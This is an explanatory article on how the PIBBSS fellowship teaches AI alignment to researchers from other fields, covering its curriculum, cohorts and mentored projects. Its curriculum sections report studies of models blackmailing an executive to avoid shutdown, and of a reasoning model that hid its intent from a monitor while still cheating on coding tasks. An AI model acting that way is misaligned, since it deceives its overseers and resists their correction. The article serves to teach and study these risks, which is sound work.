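# How PIBBSS introduces researchers from other fields to AI alignment before mentored research

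## What PIBBSS is and why its fellows study alignment first

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a research fellowship that brings people from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, philosophy and economics into AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Each fellow spends about three months on a project, usually with a mentor who already works on alignment. The early fellows began with a primer on the alignment problem, which consisted of readings, group discussion and teaching at an opening retreat.

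Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ started the programme in 2021. In the first call for fellows, PIBBSS credited a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and named as partners Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study, in Prague, and two existential risk initiatives, one Swiss and one from Stanford. Ammann led the organisation until mid-2024. In *New Executive Team and Board* (2024), Ammann announced a move to ARIA, a British government research funder, and handed the leadership to Lucas Teixeira and Dusan Nesic. The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt). It was already using the new name when it advertised the summer 2026 fellowship, which had a January deadline, but the fellowship is still called PIBBSS.

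By PIBBSS's count, its first cohort of 20 fellows in 2022 included about five philosophers, four physicists or complex-systems researchers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, three biologists, two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. The organisers had hoped for more legal and political theorists. In the 2023 cohort, Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, asked what abilities might emerge in a group of language models that a single stronger model would lack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor in the same cohort, worked on how liability law could make AI developers bear the cost of catastrophic risks.

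### The cohorts since 2022

The biggest change has been how much of the fellowship happens in one place. In 2022, fellows could work from anywhere, with an optional stay in Prague. In 2023, the whole cohort spent the second half of the programme in Prague. Nora Ammann and Dusan Nesic, who ran the programme, thought those six weeks together helped both research and motivation a good deal. For 2024, PIBBSS moved the entire three months to LISA, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in London. The 2025 programme added a track on cooperative AI, which is research on how AI systems can cooperate. PIBBSS planned to take up to six fellows for that track.

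| Cohort | Place | Fellows | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anywhere, or Prague | 20 | 12 weeks; retreats near Oxford and Prague |
| 2023 | Remote, then Prague | 18 | Three months, the second half in person |
| 2024 | London | 12 | Three-month residency |
| 2025 | | | Three months, with a cooperative AI track |
| Summer 2026 | London | | June to September; $4,000 a month and housing support |
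| November 2026 to February 2027 | Cape Town | about 20 planned | About three months; $3,000 a month, housing, workday meals and a return flight |

Almost all of this information comes from the organisers' own announcements and retrospectives. The 2024 figure is a count of the people in that year's project list, one of whom was part-time.

The Cape Town cohort is the first held outside the northern summer. PIBBSS aimed it at PhD students and postdocs but invited anyone with comparable research experience to apply. PIBBSS's first cohort began with a six-week reading group on AI risk. The Cape Town programme also opens with one, held remotely, according to the listing on Opportunity Desk (2026).

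### The field the fellows enter

Alignment is difficult partly because a machine can do exactly what its makers specified and still not do what they wanted. Quanta Magazine described one that met its objectives by always driving backward. Many alignment researchers believe the same kind of failure in a much more capable system could threaten human existence. This view gained prominence with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014.

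Researchers approach the problem in different ways. Agent foundations is theoretical work on what agency, goals and optimisation are. It aims partly to describe the kinds of agent people should want, such as one that accepts correction, and the kinds they should avoid, such as one that seeks power. Prosaic alignment is work on aligning systems built with current machine-learning methods. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces its outputs.

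The choice between agent foundations and prosaic alignment matters a lot for a newcomer. A decision theorist or a complex-systems physicist already knows much of the vocabulary of agent foundations, and its questions resemble ones they would ask anyway. Prosaic alignment requires a working knowledge of machine learning that many of them lack.

### The argument for recruiting outsiders

Ammann and TJ's case for the fellowship appeared in December 2021, according to GreaterWrong's *PIBBSS* index of posts. It starts from a problem in alignment research, which is that the systems that worry people most do not exist yet, so researchers cannot test them as they would a drug.

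That leaves indirect methods. Researchers can experiment on current models and hope the lessons carry over to stronger ones, or they can reason mathematically about idealised agents. Ammann and TJ wanted more research of a rarer kind, which studies intelligent behaviour where it already occurs. Other disciplines have long studied brains, evolving populations, languages and institutions. All of these adapt, and many learn, withstand shocks or behave as if they had goals. In its 2024 call for applicants, PIBBSS described this approach as an "epistemic bet" that parallels between natural and artificial systems can explain key parts of the alignment problem.

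The starting premise is somewhat dated, because researchers can now test capable language models directly. The fellowship has adapted, and its organisers noted more work on present-day systems in 2024 than in 2023. But testing a current model doesn't settle how a later, stronger one will behave, so the argument still holds in a weaker form.

A parallel is useful only if an insight about one system remains true, or at least informative, when someone applies it to the other. Ammann's name for the work of getting it across is epistemic translation. It involves carrying an insight from one kind of system to another while checking where the analogy holds and where it breaks. Swapping one vocabulary for another is not enough, and some pairs of subjects will never support the exercise (the founders' example was magic and pizza). Done properly, it requires someone to:

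- know the other field in detail;
- know alignment in detail;
- spot which of the field's concepts bear on an alignment problem;
- work the comparison through until it yields something specific or fails;
- understand how it fails, since that can be informative too.

In 2021, alignment researchers had to do everything on this list themselves, and few had time to master a second discipline. The founders could name one clear exception, Steve Byrnes, who had more or less learned neuroscience for the purpose. The others missed promising analogies, left them unexplored, or pursued them badly.

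Most people who had the knowledge had never heard of alignment. Their own fields did not reward work on it, and it was hard to learn, especially from outside computer science. When Ammann and Nesic wrote about the 2023 cohort, they knew of no other programme that specifically offered such people a way into technical AI safety.

Even when both sides are willing, one field's ideas may be in a form the other can't use. A computer scientist may know that political philosophers have thought deeply about justice but be unable to use their ideas until someone expresses them in terms of games or algorithms. Ammann thought this translation was central to making fields useful to each other, and that almost nobody was paying for it.

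The fellowship divides the work between a mentor who knows alignment and a fellow who knows another field. The fellow still needs to study alignment because a mentor cannot ask for a concept they have never met, and a fellow cannot offer it without knowing what the mentor is stuck on. At least one of them has to understand something of both subjects, and PIBBSS gives the primer to the fellow. This arrangement rests on the assumption that a few weeks of alignment will help a neuroscientist more than a few weeks of neuroscience would help an alignment researcher, which seems plausible given how long a doctorate takes.

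### Evolution as a model for learned goals

One of the founders' examples, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, shows how much work a good analogy takes. The paper draws on human evolution to consider what training might produce in an AI system.

Natural selection is a kind of search through variations that keeps the ones that spread their genes. It produced humans, who also search, by comparing possible actions and choosing the ones that best serve their goals. Those goals are not the same as spreading genes, as the popularity of contraception shows.

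In AI, the counterpart of natural selection is the training algorithm, which searches through possible settings of a neural network. Genetic fitness corresponds to the training objective, the score the algorithm is designed to improve. The human corresponds to the trained network, and human wants correspond to whatever goal the network has picked up, if it has one. Hubinger and colleagues called a network that does its own goal-directed search a mesa-optimiser. The analogy raises the worry that such a network could score well throughout training while pursuing some other goal. This is possible because training rewards behaviour, and two different goals can lead to the same behaviour until circumstances change.

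The analogy could fail in several ways. Selection acts on genomes, which build brains that then learn for decades, whereas gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the network's connections directly. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, while gradient descent calculates which small change to each connection would improve the score. Developers also choose the training data, test the network along the way and can start again, which has no equivalent in evolution. Any of these differences might make mismatched goals rarer in networks than in humans, or change what the mismatch looks like. So the example is good evidence that a search process *can* produce a searcher with aims of its own, but poor evidence about how often this will happen in AI.

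An evolutionary biologist would probably raise the point about genomes unprompted, and a machine-learning researcher would raise the one about gradients, but getting both into one conversation proved hard. After the first summer, the organisers concluded that too little was known about which structures in evolution match which structures in deep learning (machine learning that uses many-layered networks). Projects of this sort had to develop new concepts almost from scratch, and the ones that gained momentum tended to have fellows who already knew some machine learning. A 2023 fellow similarly reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into interpretability, and that some might be of no use there.

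### What the founders thought could go wrong

Ammann and TJ published a list of likely failures before the first cohort began, with a response to each.

Shallow analogies between AI and other fields are useless at best and confusing at worst. The founders cited the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of attempts to forecast the arrival of advanced AI from biological quantities. Their main protection was to pair each fellow with a mentor. The fellow would know the source field well enough to spot a superficial likeness, the mentor would catch mistakes about AI, and colleagues on both sides would add further scrutiny. This is reasonable, but a fellow new to alignment is badly placed to tell a mentor that a comparison fails on the AI side, so in practice the check could depend heavily on the mentor.

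Fellows could waste effort, because it may take weeks of work to find out whether an analogy is any good. The founders proposed that alignment researchers suggest the projects, and that a mentor's willingness to give time to a project serve as a rough measure of its value. They also proposed that the short fellowship favour exploration, since a few successes could make up for many failed attempts. This second point is stronger than the first. A mentor's enthusiasm is a decent guide to what alignment researchers already find interesting, but outsiders are valuable partly because they might bring something those researchers would not have thought to ask for.

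People from such different fields might misunderstand each other too often to make progress. The founders had no real remedy for this. They granted that interdisciplinary research is hard, as is good research of any kind, and said the fellowship existed partly to learn more about the problem and solve it as well as possible.

The founders had seen that academic careers gave outsiders no reason to take up alignment, but their list left out how those careers might affect people who had already joined. After the first summer, they suspected that academic incentives had led fellows to favour paper-like work over quicker posts that other researchers could criticise sooner.

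### What the primer has to achieve

Fellows arrive with years of training in their own field and often almost none in alignment, and the primer lasts only a few weeks. In that time, it has to explain the open problems well enough that a biologist notices when something familiar bears on one of them. It also has to teach enough about how AI systems work for fellows to see where a comparison fails. The amount they need depends on the project. A philosopher going into agent foundations may need little machine learning, while someone applying evolutionary theory to neural networks needs a good deal. Fellows also have to finish the primer able to argue with their mentors, since without that ability they lose most of the protection against shallow analogies.

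However, an introduction to alignment could teach fellows to see the problem as their mentors do. Ammann argued for drawing on outside fields partly because a young discipline can settle too early on one way of framing its problems. Ammann compared this to economics, where researchers may choose carefully among growth models without ever questioning the assumption, shared by all the models, that people are rational and markets tend to equilibrium. A primer that presented a single account of AI risk as settled could narrow the thinking of biologists and philosophers in the same way, and much of the reason for recruiting them would be lost.

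## The primer: readings, discussion and retreats

Of the 20 fellows in 2022, PIBBSS counted six with almost no exposure to AI risk, ten who knew of it but not the technical discussion, and four with some technical exposure. The primer therefore had to start near the beginning without boring the four who knew more. It also couldn't assume a shared vocabulary, since words like "information" and "selection" mean different things to a physicist, a biologist and an economist.

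TJ led the effort to expand the first cohort's readings into a longer curriculum, "Key Phenomena in AI Risk", with input from Ammann, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sahil Kulshrestha, who had facilitated the 2022 group. PIBBSS opened it to the public in 2023. The curriculum deals mainly with systems that competently pursue the wrong thing, and mostly leaves out proposed solutions.

### What the curriculum teaches

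After an introductory meeting, participants spend the first full week on whether an algorithm could carry out goal-directed thinking, which the curriculum calls consequentialist cognition and which means choosing actions by their expected results. A chess program does a narrow version of this when it lists possible moves, works out what each might lead to, scores the results and plays the best move. This procedure doesn't require consciousness or desire. With a good enough model of the world, the same steps could in principle produce a plan for running a company.

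A biologist would want to distinguish planning from behaviour that only looks goal-directed. A bacterium that swims towards sugar follows a chemical routine and can't work out a route around a barrier, as a planner can. This ability makes a planner more useful but harder to stop.

Some researchers also argue that capable systems will tend towards consistent goals. Iliad (2026), which runs alignment courses for mathematicians, teaches a version of this argument. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started with less money. On this view, any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had consistent preferences. A commenter on Iliad's materials disputed that conclusion and was surprised that the course left out the published case against it. For instance, an agent could have no preference between some options and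 still avoid losses by remembering what it had already turned down. A fellow from decision theory could contribute to this dispute in the first week.

Week two covers why such a system would be hard to direct. One problem is choosing a good objective, which sociologists know from institutions. A school that the government judges by exam results may push out weaker pupils, which raises the score but defeats its purpose. The other problem is that a trained system may not adopt even a well-chosen objective, as in the comparison with human evolution. Courses often call these problems outer and inner alignment. Greater intelligence would not fix either one if, as the orthogonality thesis claims, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

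The third week covers instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to build the world's tallest tower would both find it useful to have money and stay alive. An AI system with a long-term goal could likewise have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. It wouldn't need the survival drive that animals evolved, because it could recognize that it can't achieve anything once it stops running. MAIA, an AI safety student group at MIT, introduces beginners to the idea in *Week 4* of its course through a 2018 explainer by Robert Miles.

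There is now evidence from real models on this week's topic. *Agentic Misalignment* (Aengus Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models in simulated companies. In one scenario, the model had access to company emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried blackmail in 96% of runs, without being told to protect themselves. The researchers built the scenario to leave few other options, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the models would try blackmail in ordinary use.

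In week four, participants study systems that seek to predict everything. Such a system could be dangerous even if it only answers questions. Better predictions need more data and computing power, so a system that tried hard to improve its predictions could have the same reasons as any other planner to acquire both. Predictions can also change what they describe. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can cause the run that ruins it, and a system scored on accuracy would get credit for being right. This worry is much weaker for a model that learns from a fixed set of past data, because its outputs can't change the answers it is scored against.

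Week five covers oversight, and evolutionary biologists already know a parallel from their own field. Predators that hunt by sight remove the prey they can see, so the survivors are better camouflaged. Similarly, an overseer can penalise only the bad behaviour they notice. A system can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by hiding what it does, and training may favour hiding if that is easier to learn.

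In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI produced this effect in a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model sometimes cheated on programming tasks, and a second model could often detect the cheating by reading that reasoning. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to keep its intentions out of the text but still cheated at a significant rate. This demonstrates the week's claim fairly directly, at least for one kind of oversight.

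The sixth week drops the assumption of a single powerful system. Many systems could still push the world in a direction nobody wants, even if they have no common goal and perhaps work against each other. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen more than two billion years ago without coordinating, and probably poisoned many other microbes. An economist might think of factories that each pollute a little. With AI, the pressure could come from thousands of systems that all optimize for something easy to measure, such as clicks or revenue. Correcting one would barely help, and a competitor might take its place.

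This order is logical, but it suits some disciplines better than others. Economists, sociologists and legal scholars don't reach the topic closest to their own work until the sixth week, after weeks focused mainly on a single planning agent. Since PIBBSS wanted more people from these fields, it might be worth trying that topic earlier.

### How the groups read and discussed

The 2022 group used a format called "Deep Read". In a deep reading group, members take turns reading a text aloud, mark it up and stop at intervals to discuss it. Nobody needs to prepare, but an article that takes 20 minutes to read alone can take an hour and a half in the group. PIBBSS was very happy with the format, though it's unclear how closely the fellows' sessions followed this description.

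In the public version, participants did at least two hours of reading a week as homework and then joined a 90-minute online discussion. Groups had four to eight members, including a facilitator who knew the subject well. PIBBSS chose applicants based on their motivation and how much difference the course was likely to make to them.

The first public round ran in July and August 2023. After feedback from participants and facilitators, PIBBSS made the readings more focused, added more technical optional ones and extended the course from seven weeks to eight, with the last week for reflection (PIBBSS, 2023). It planned six groups for the second round, from November 2023 to January 2024, with room for 18 to 42 people besides the facilitators.

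PIBBSS then hoped to run the course about three times a year, with another round starting in February or March 2024. There is no sign that this third public round took place. It is less clear which cohorts of fellows had their own reading group. Ammann and Nesic reported that the 2023 fellows took part in reading groups that TJ had developed, but PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2024 lists an opening retreat and no reading group among that year's main elements. The call for the Cape Town cohort by PIBBSS (2026) doesn't list one either, but Opportunity Desk's notice for the same cohort does. If a programme summary doesn't mention a reading group, that is therefore only weak evidence that the fellows didn't have one.

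### The opening retreat in 2022

Fellows met near Oxford at the start of the summer, along with mentors and a few guests. The teaching fell into four blocks:

- Introduction to AI risk. Besides instrumental convergence, this included the security mindset, which is the habit of assuming that something will find and exploit any flaw in a design. Another session dealt with pluralism in risk models, meaning that researchers hold several different accounts of how AI could cause a disaster.
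- Epistemology of alignment research. Fellows discussed how anyone can reason about systems that don't exist yet, and how to tell a sound analogy from a misleading one.
- Mathematical methods. There were introductory lectures on information theory, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A further talk covered the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learners will settle on many of the same concepts.
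- Research frontiers and the design space of AI. One session compared possible systems that differ in how capable, goal-directed and aligned they are. Another presented a map of research topics that PIBBSS had drawn up from conversations with mentors.

The second block is the most distinctive. PIBBSS was asking fellows to apply ideas from one field to another, and in this block they could learn to do that carefully. A general course on AI risk could leave this block out. The third block covered some theory but little of the machine learning that several projects turned out to need.

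After the retreat, teaching continued with a talk roughly every two weeks. Speakers included Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and Michael Levin, a biologist who spoke about agency at different levels of living systems. A second retreat near Prague, a few weeks before the end, was mostly for feedback on projects but included talks on why parts of alignment are hard and on problems with the idea of consequentialist cognition. Fellows also practised double crux, a method in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. They tried it on the question of whether representations play a fundamentally different role in human cognition than in that of cells.

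### The time it takes

At 3.5 hours a week, the seven-week reading group takes 24.5 hours, or about three working days, and the eight-week version takes 28 hours. The seven-week version equals about 5% of the 480 hours in a 12-week fellowship at 40 hours a week. Both reading-group totals assume the minimum reading, although they may slightly overstate the time spent in the introductory week.

The retreat could double that time. In 2023, each retreat lasted four or five days, or 32 to 40 hours at eight hours a day, though fellows would spend some of that time planning research and getting to know people. Even counting the full retreat, they would spend less than two working weeks on the subject before starting research in it.

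### An illustrative session

The following 90-minute session is invented. A facilitator meets with a biologist, an economist, a philosopher and a neuroscientist who have all read an introduction to instrumental convergence. The session draws on *Using Structured Reading Groups to Facilitate Deep Learning*, a paper on teaching sociology that describes a format in which students prepare for rotating roles such as devil's advocate and "creative connector".

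1. For ten minutes, everyone writes down the main claim without using any AI vocabulary, and the group compares versions.
2. For 15 minutes, they read the hardest passage aloud and settle what it means.
3. For 30 minutes, each person tests the claim in their own field. The biologist points out that tapeworms have lost their gut, so an organism can do well by shedding abilities. The economist says that firms with very different products all want cash, but many hand it back to shareholders once they have enough.
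4. For 25 minutes, the philosopher plays devil's advocate and argues that a thing can be useful to a system without the system ever pursuing it. The facilitator asks which features of an AI system would settle the matter, such as whether it plans ahead or has a goal it can finish.
5. For the last ten minutes, the neuroscientist records one comparison that held up, one that broke and a question for a mentor.

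The tapeworm is a good example of a useful failure. Its host digests food for it, which suggests that the pressure to gain abilities depends on how much the environment already provides. This claim is more precise than the one the group began with, and someone could then ask whether it holds for AI systems.

### Homework or reading together

The best evidence for having participants read during sessions comes from HAIST and MAIA, the AI safety student groups at Harvard and MIT. They adapted a well-known alignment course into eight two-hour meetings with no homework. Two organisers thought this worked better than the take-home readings HAIST had used before. Participants gave the HAIST programme 8.6 out of 10, and their average interest in an AI safety career rose from 4.7 to 7.4 on the survey.

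Those numbers are biased in the course's favour. About 40% of participants dropped out, and only about 45% answered the first survey and 65% the last, so the later average comes disproportionately from people who liked the course enough to stay. The organisers acknowledged this. They also credited good facilitators, selective admissions and printed readings for the results, and did not know whether the format would work online. MAIA (2026) still assigns no outside work, even in its online summer groups, so it evidently finds the format practical online.

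MATS, another mentored research programme in AI safety, shortened its discussion course because participants had struggled to make time for it later in the programme. It also picked out a few core readings each week because many participants could not finish them all. PIBBSS avoided some of these problems by holding its reading group before the fellowship, when fellows did not yet have fellowship projects to work on, though they presumably had jobs or theses.

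Homework probably makes more sense for PIBBSS's fellows than for undergraduates. Researchers with doctorates are used to reading alone, and they can cover far more text in two hours that way than in 90 minutes of reading aloud. But they are used to reading in their own field and may misunderstand an unfamiliar one without noticing. Reading one difficult passage together, as in the sketch above, would help them catch some of those mistakes without taking much time.

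### What to teach first

"Key Phenomena" puts problems before solutions, so newcomers can think about a difficulty before they learn how alignment researchers usually tackle it. That fits the reason for recruiting them. The drawback is that a fellow may spend weeks reinventing a known method, or may not see why a mentor finds one question more tractable than another. A mentor can correct this quickly, so the order seems right for a primer that leads straight into supervised work, though it would be a worse choice for someone studying alone.

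Even without solutions, the curriculum isn't neutral, because its choice of problems reflects the assumption that goal-directed optimisation is the main thing to worry about. PIBBSS's retreats partly balanced this with sessions on competing risk models and on doubts about consequentialist cognition.

The case for teaching concepts before machine-learning practice is weaker. A philosopher can follow all six weeks without knowing how a neural network learns, which makes the course welcoming, but several of its claims depend on that knowledge. For example, whether training would favour deception depends partly on what the training method rewards and how. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) begins its summer course with self-paced material on neural networks, transformers (the design behind today's language models) and backpropagation (the calculation used to work out how to adjust a network's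 connections). PIBBSS's second public round offered more technical readings but left them optional, and the people who most needed them may well have been the most likely to skip them. A short compulsory introduction to how a network learns would probably have been better.

### The Iliad Intensive

Iliad's course, the Intensive, shows what a much longer primer can include. Iliad developed the course and a three-month mentored fellowship from a research residency it had piloted with PIBBSS. According to Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), excellent work in the Intensive can help a student get into the fellowship, which Iliad ran with PrincInt in summer 2026.

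The April 2026 Intensive had 16 students from 40 applicants. Iliad looked mainly for mathematical ability, usually from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Students worked in London for about 6.5 hours a day, five days a week, for four weeks, or about 130 hours in total. That is more than five times the hours of PIBBSS's seven-week course, and several times those of other introductory programmes, including the core of the *AI Futurism Reading List* from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

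| Course | Format | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| HAIST and MAIA's adapted course | Eight two-hour meetings, no homework | 16 |
| Key Phenomena, summer 2023 | Seven weeks | At least 24.5 |
| Key Phenomena, second round | Eight weeks | At least 28 |
| Redwood Research's core list | Four weeks | Under 32 |
| Iliad Intensive, April 2026 | Four weeks, full-time | About 130 |

Iliad used the extra time for practice as well as more topics. Students heard lectures, read papers, solved mathematical problems and wrote code, and the organisers' early impression was that they liked the exercises and the variety. One day covered how to train neural networks in practice, with separate morning groups for people with more and less experience. For reinforcement learning, students could choose between proving theorems and programming. PIBBSS fellows also arrive with very different levels of preparation, and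 PIBBSS could copy this kind of split more easily than the whole course.

The rest would be difficult to transfer. Iliad can teach singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, in one day because its students already know the mathematics. A political theorist would need months of preparation first. Iliad chose students with similar backgrounds but still received complaints about uneven teaching, and some participants questioned the choice of topics.

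Iliad has since changed the timing of the course and the fellowship, scheduling its September 2026 Intensive and its autumn fellowship to start on the same day in London and inviting fellows to drop in on lectures. Fellows can choose the lectures they need after finding a gap in their knowledge while working on a project. But studying then competes with research for their time, which is why MATS shortened its course.

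## From the primer to a research project with a mentor

The fellowship had 121 applicants in 2022. The organisers gave work tasks to about 60 of them, interviewed about 40 and ended up with 20 fellows, roughly one applicant in six. PIBBSS counted only accepted offers, so some interviewees may have turned down a place.

### Experience and field

Fellows with little research experience struggled more over the summer, and the organisers thought more structure would have helped them. A fellow has to learn a new field, find a manageable question in it and write up an answer in about three months. Someone with a doctorate has done the last two before. PIBBSS decided to be more reluctant to accept people without graduate-level experience, though it didn't rule them out.

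The 2023 fellows had about three more years of research experience on average than earlier fellows, according to Ammann and Nesic (2024), and the typical fellow was a late-stage PhD student or postdoc. Seniority rose again in 2024, and PIBBSS attributed more sophisticated and complete research to this rise. PIBBSS may be right, but the organisers also improved support for fellows in both years, so the two effects are hard to separate. If a fellow comes to each weekly check-in without a next step of their own, that is an early sign that they lack the necessary experience.

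The first call attracted plenty of philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, but too few people from legal and political theory, institutional economics and analytical sociology. In *PIBBSS Fellowship*, Gajdova (2022) had named sociology, legal theory and political economy among the fields PIBBSS wanted, and had offered $500 for referring a successful applicant. The organisers gave no reason for the shortfall. Perhaps the call didn't reach many political theorists because it went out on online forums popular with people already interested in AI risk.

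Most of the 2023 projects also drew on natural systems, and Ammann and Nesic said only that they had gained more traction with people who study such systems. Counting applicants by field at every stage would help locate the problem. If few sociologists apply, the problem is probably outreach, but if many apply and few get in, the organisers should look at their selection criteria or their list of mentors. PIBBSS based its 2022 verdict on the applicant pool, which suggests that outreach was the problem.

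### Finding a project and a mentor

In the original design, alignment researchers proposed projects and PIBBSS looked for fellows with the right background. For 2022, the researcher Jan Kulveit proposed a project that began with ecology. Energy-rich ecosystems such as rainforests contain many species with simple ways of feeding, while energy-poor ones have fewer species, several of which are more versatile at finding food. Kulveit wanted to know whether this pattern holds widely, and whether plentiful computing power would similarly favour many specialised AI services over a single general system. An ecologist could start on the first question without knowing anything about alignment, but would need some knowledge of it to start on the second.

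For the Cape Town cohort, PIBBSS told applicants that they didn't need a project in mind. Applicants sent a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words, and could include samples of their work. Over three further interview stages, successful applicants would discuss their interests, develop a proposal and find a mentor. This process gives fellows more say in the topic, though some mentors still set it. In summer 2026, one mentor, who worked on a mathematical theory of alignment, asked fellows to choose a topic from a list and required experience of proving original theorems.

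Under either system, a fellow may commit to a project before studying the problem it addresses. PIBBSS planned to make its final Cape Town decisions by mid-September, so fellows would probably agree on a proposal before they joined the reading group on AI risk.

Choosing a project before doing the reading lets a fellow read with a question in mind, and the mentor has already judged the project worth doing. But the fellow can't yet judge it independently. If a biologist then thinks of something more useful from their own field while reading, they may feel obliged to carry on with the original plan.

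The simplest remedy is to treat the proposal as provisional and set a date for revising it, a week or two into the fellowship. Organisers could then compare the original and revised proposals. Some projects will rightly stay the same, but if none change, the primer probably has little influence on the research. It is also a bad sign if a fellow can explain why the project matters only by repeating the mentor's words.

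### Which projects made progress in 2022

PIBBSS divided the first cohort's work into six areas. One was the alignment of complex systems, which studies how adaptive behaviour arises among many interacting parts. Another was digital minds, which includes the moral status of minds that run on computers. A third, the foundations of prosaic alignment, covered topics such as interpretability, deception and how systems learn human values.

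| Area | Fellows | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | About 5 | 4 |
| Alignment of complex systems | About 4 | 3 |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | About 2 | 2 |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | About 5 | 5 |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 |
| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 |

Projects in agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds progressed most consistently. These areas share the most concepts with the fellows' own fields, so PIBBSS mainly had to nudge fellows towards the versions of their usual questions that matter for alignment. Even so, PIBBSS estimated that only about half of these nine projects gained momentum.

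Results varied more among the five projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment, and mentors were less excited about these projects afterwards than about the others. The link between success and earlier knowledge of machine learning is based on these five projects, so one or two different outcomes could erase it. PIBBSS didn't publish a result for each project.

Still, the link is plausible. Suppose an evolutionary biologist wants to apply a theory of selection to the training of a neural network. The theory requires a population, differences between its members and some form of inheritance. Ordinary training changes a single network a little at each step, so it isn't obvious what the population would be. A biologist who knows how training works can look for a substitute or quickly drop the idea. Without that knowledge, the biologist may spend the summer on a comparison that doesn't apply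 to the actual system.

PIBBSS should not simply favour the areas where transfer is easiest. The organisers noted that research in those areas helps alignment mostly indirectly, by improving predictions of how AI will behave or informing later technical work. A decision theorist could also spend a productive summer on a question they would have studied anyway. Organisers can check for this by asking what an alignment researcher would do differently if the project succeeded.

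PIBBSS's planned remedies for the machine-learning gap were:

- to teach machine-learning algorithms and interpretability, and improve the existing teaching on information theory and reinforcement learning;
- to give fellows on prosaic projects more help with their research during the summer;
- to put more weight on earlier experience of machine learning when choosing people for those projects.

Selecting for experience is the most reliable of these, but it shrinks the pool of outsiders the fellowship exists to recruit. The teaching and research help don't seem to have been enough on their own. In 2024, when more fellows worked with current AI systems, PIBBSS still listed technical support for experiments among the things it needed to improve.

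Organisers could discover the gap before September. At the end of the primer, they could ask each fellow on a prosaic project what in a neural network corresponds to each term of their analogy, and what result would count against the analogy. Anyone who can't answer probably needs a technical collaborator or a different project.

### From cancer cells to language models

Matthew Clarke joined the 2024 cohort after ten years of modelling the regulatory networks of cancer cells, in which genes and proteins switch one another on and off. At University College London, Clarke had used such models to predict how tumours become resistant to radiotherapy. A drug that blocks one part of a network can fail because another part compensates, so researchers in this field get used to asking how the parts behave together.

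Clarke's mentor, Joseph Bloom, worked on sparse autoencoders, which are a tool for interpretability. As a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret one by one, since a single number may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the list in a more readable form:

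1. An encoder converts the activations, *h*, into a new list, *z*. This list can be longer than the original, but only a few of its entries are active (not zero) for any one token.
2. Each entry in *z*, called a latent, has its own direction in the space of activations. A decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, in proportion to their strength, to produce a reconstruction, *ĥ*.
3. Training adjusts both parts to reduce ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λΩ(*z*). The first term measures the error in the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many latents at once, and λ sets the size of that penalty.

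*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a common version of the training objective. Since the autoencoder can use only a few latents at a time, it often learns ones that correspond to recognisable things. For example, *Position* (2025) says that early versions trained on images learned edges. With a language model, researchers look at the text that activates a latent and label the latent accordingly, for example as "Monday".

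These labels are easiest to use if the latents are independent, and Clarke investigated whether they are. The project measured how often latents were active together in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and drew networks of those that co-occurred. As a hypothetical example, if one latent is active on 2% of tokens and another on 3%, they would both be active on 0.06% of tokens by chance, or 600 in a million. If they are both active on 6,000 in a million, they are clearly not independent.

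Clarke (2024) reported in *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* that latents co-occurred more than chance would predict, even in large autoencoders. Some clusters of latents jointly tracked the days of the week or a token's position in a web address. Others seemed to represent uncertainty about which meaning of a word applied.

In the weekday cluster, one latent stood for a particular day and another for whether the token included a space. Clarke explained in an online comment that when both were active, each was about half as strong as the day latent was alone. Someone looking only at the day latent could therefore mistake an ordinary "Monday" for a weak example of that day.

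Clarke also noticed that clusters combining meanings often had a hub with spokes, while in clusters for ambiguous words nearly every latent was linked to every other. A cluster for web addresses didn't fit this pattern, and Clarke had not yet worked out how far a cluster's structure reveals its function. Biologists face much the same question with regulatory networks.

The main result became more modest as the work went on. In the October 2024 talk, Clarke suggested that researchers might need to interpret some latents as a group. *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* later concluded that the latents remained largely interpretable on their own. The clusters also became smaller and rarer in wider autoencoders, so they may mostly be a property of small ones. PIBBSS's description of the project as "challenging basic assumptions" now looks too strong.

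This outcome also shows where the comparison with biology fails. Genes exist whether or not anyone models them, but the latents depend on which autoencoder a researcher trains. Bloom likened the tool to an imperfect microscope, whose users can't always tell scratches on the lens from real structure, and saw the project as an investigation of one scratch. A link in a regulatory network also means that one part affects another, whereas co-occurrence is only a correlation. To test for causes, the team would have had to alter groups of latents and see how the model responded. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom listed this as a stretch goal in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* when they sought money to finish the work.

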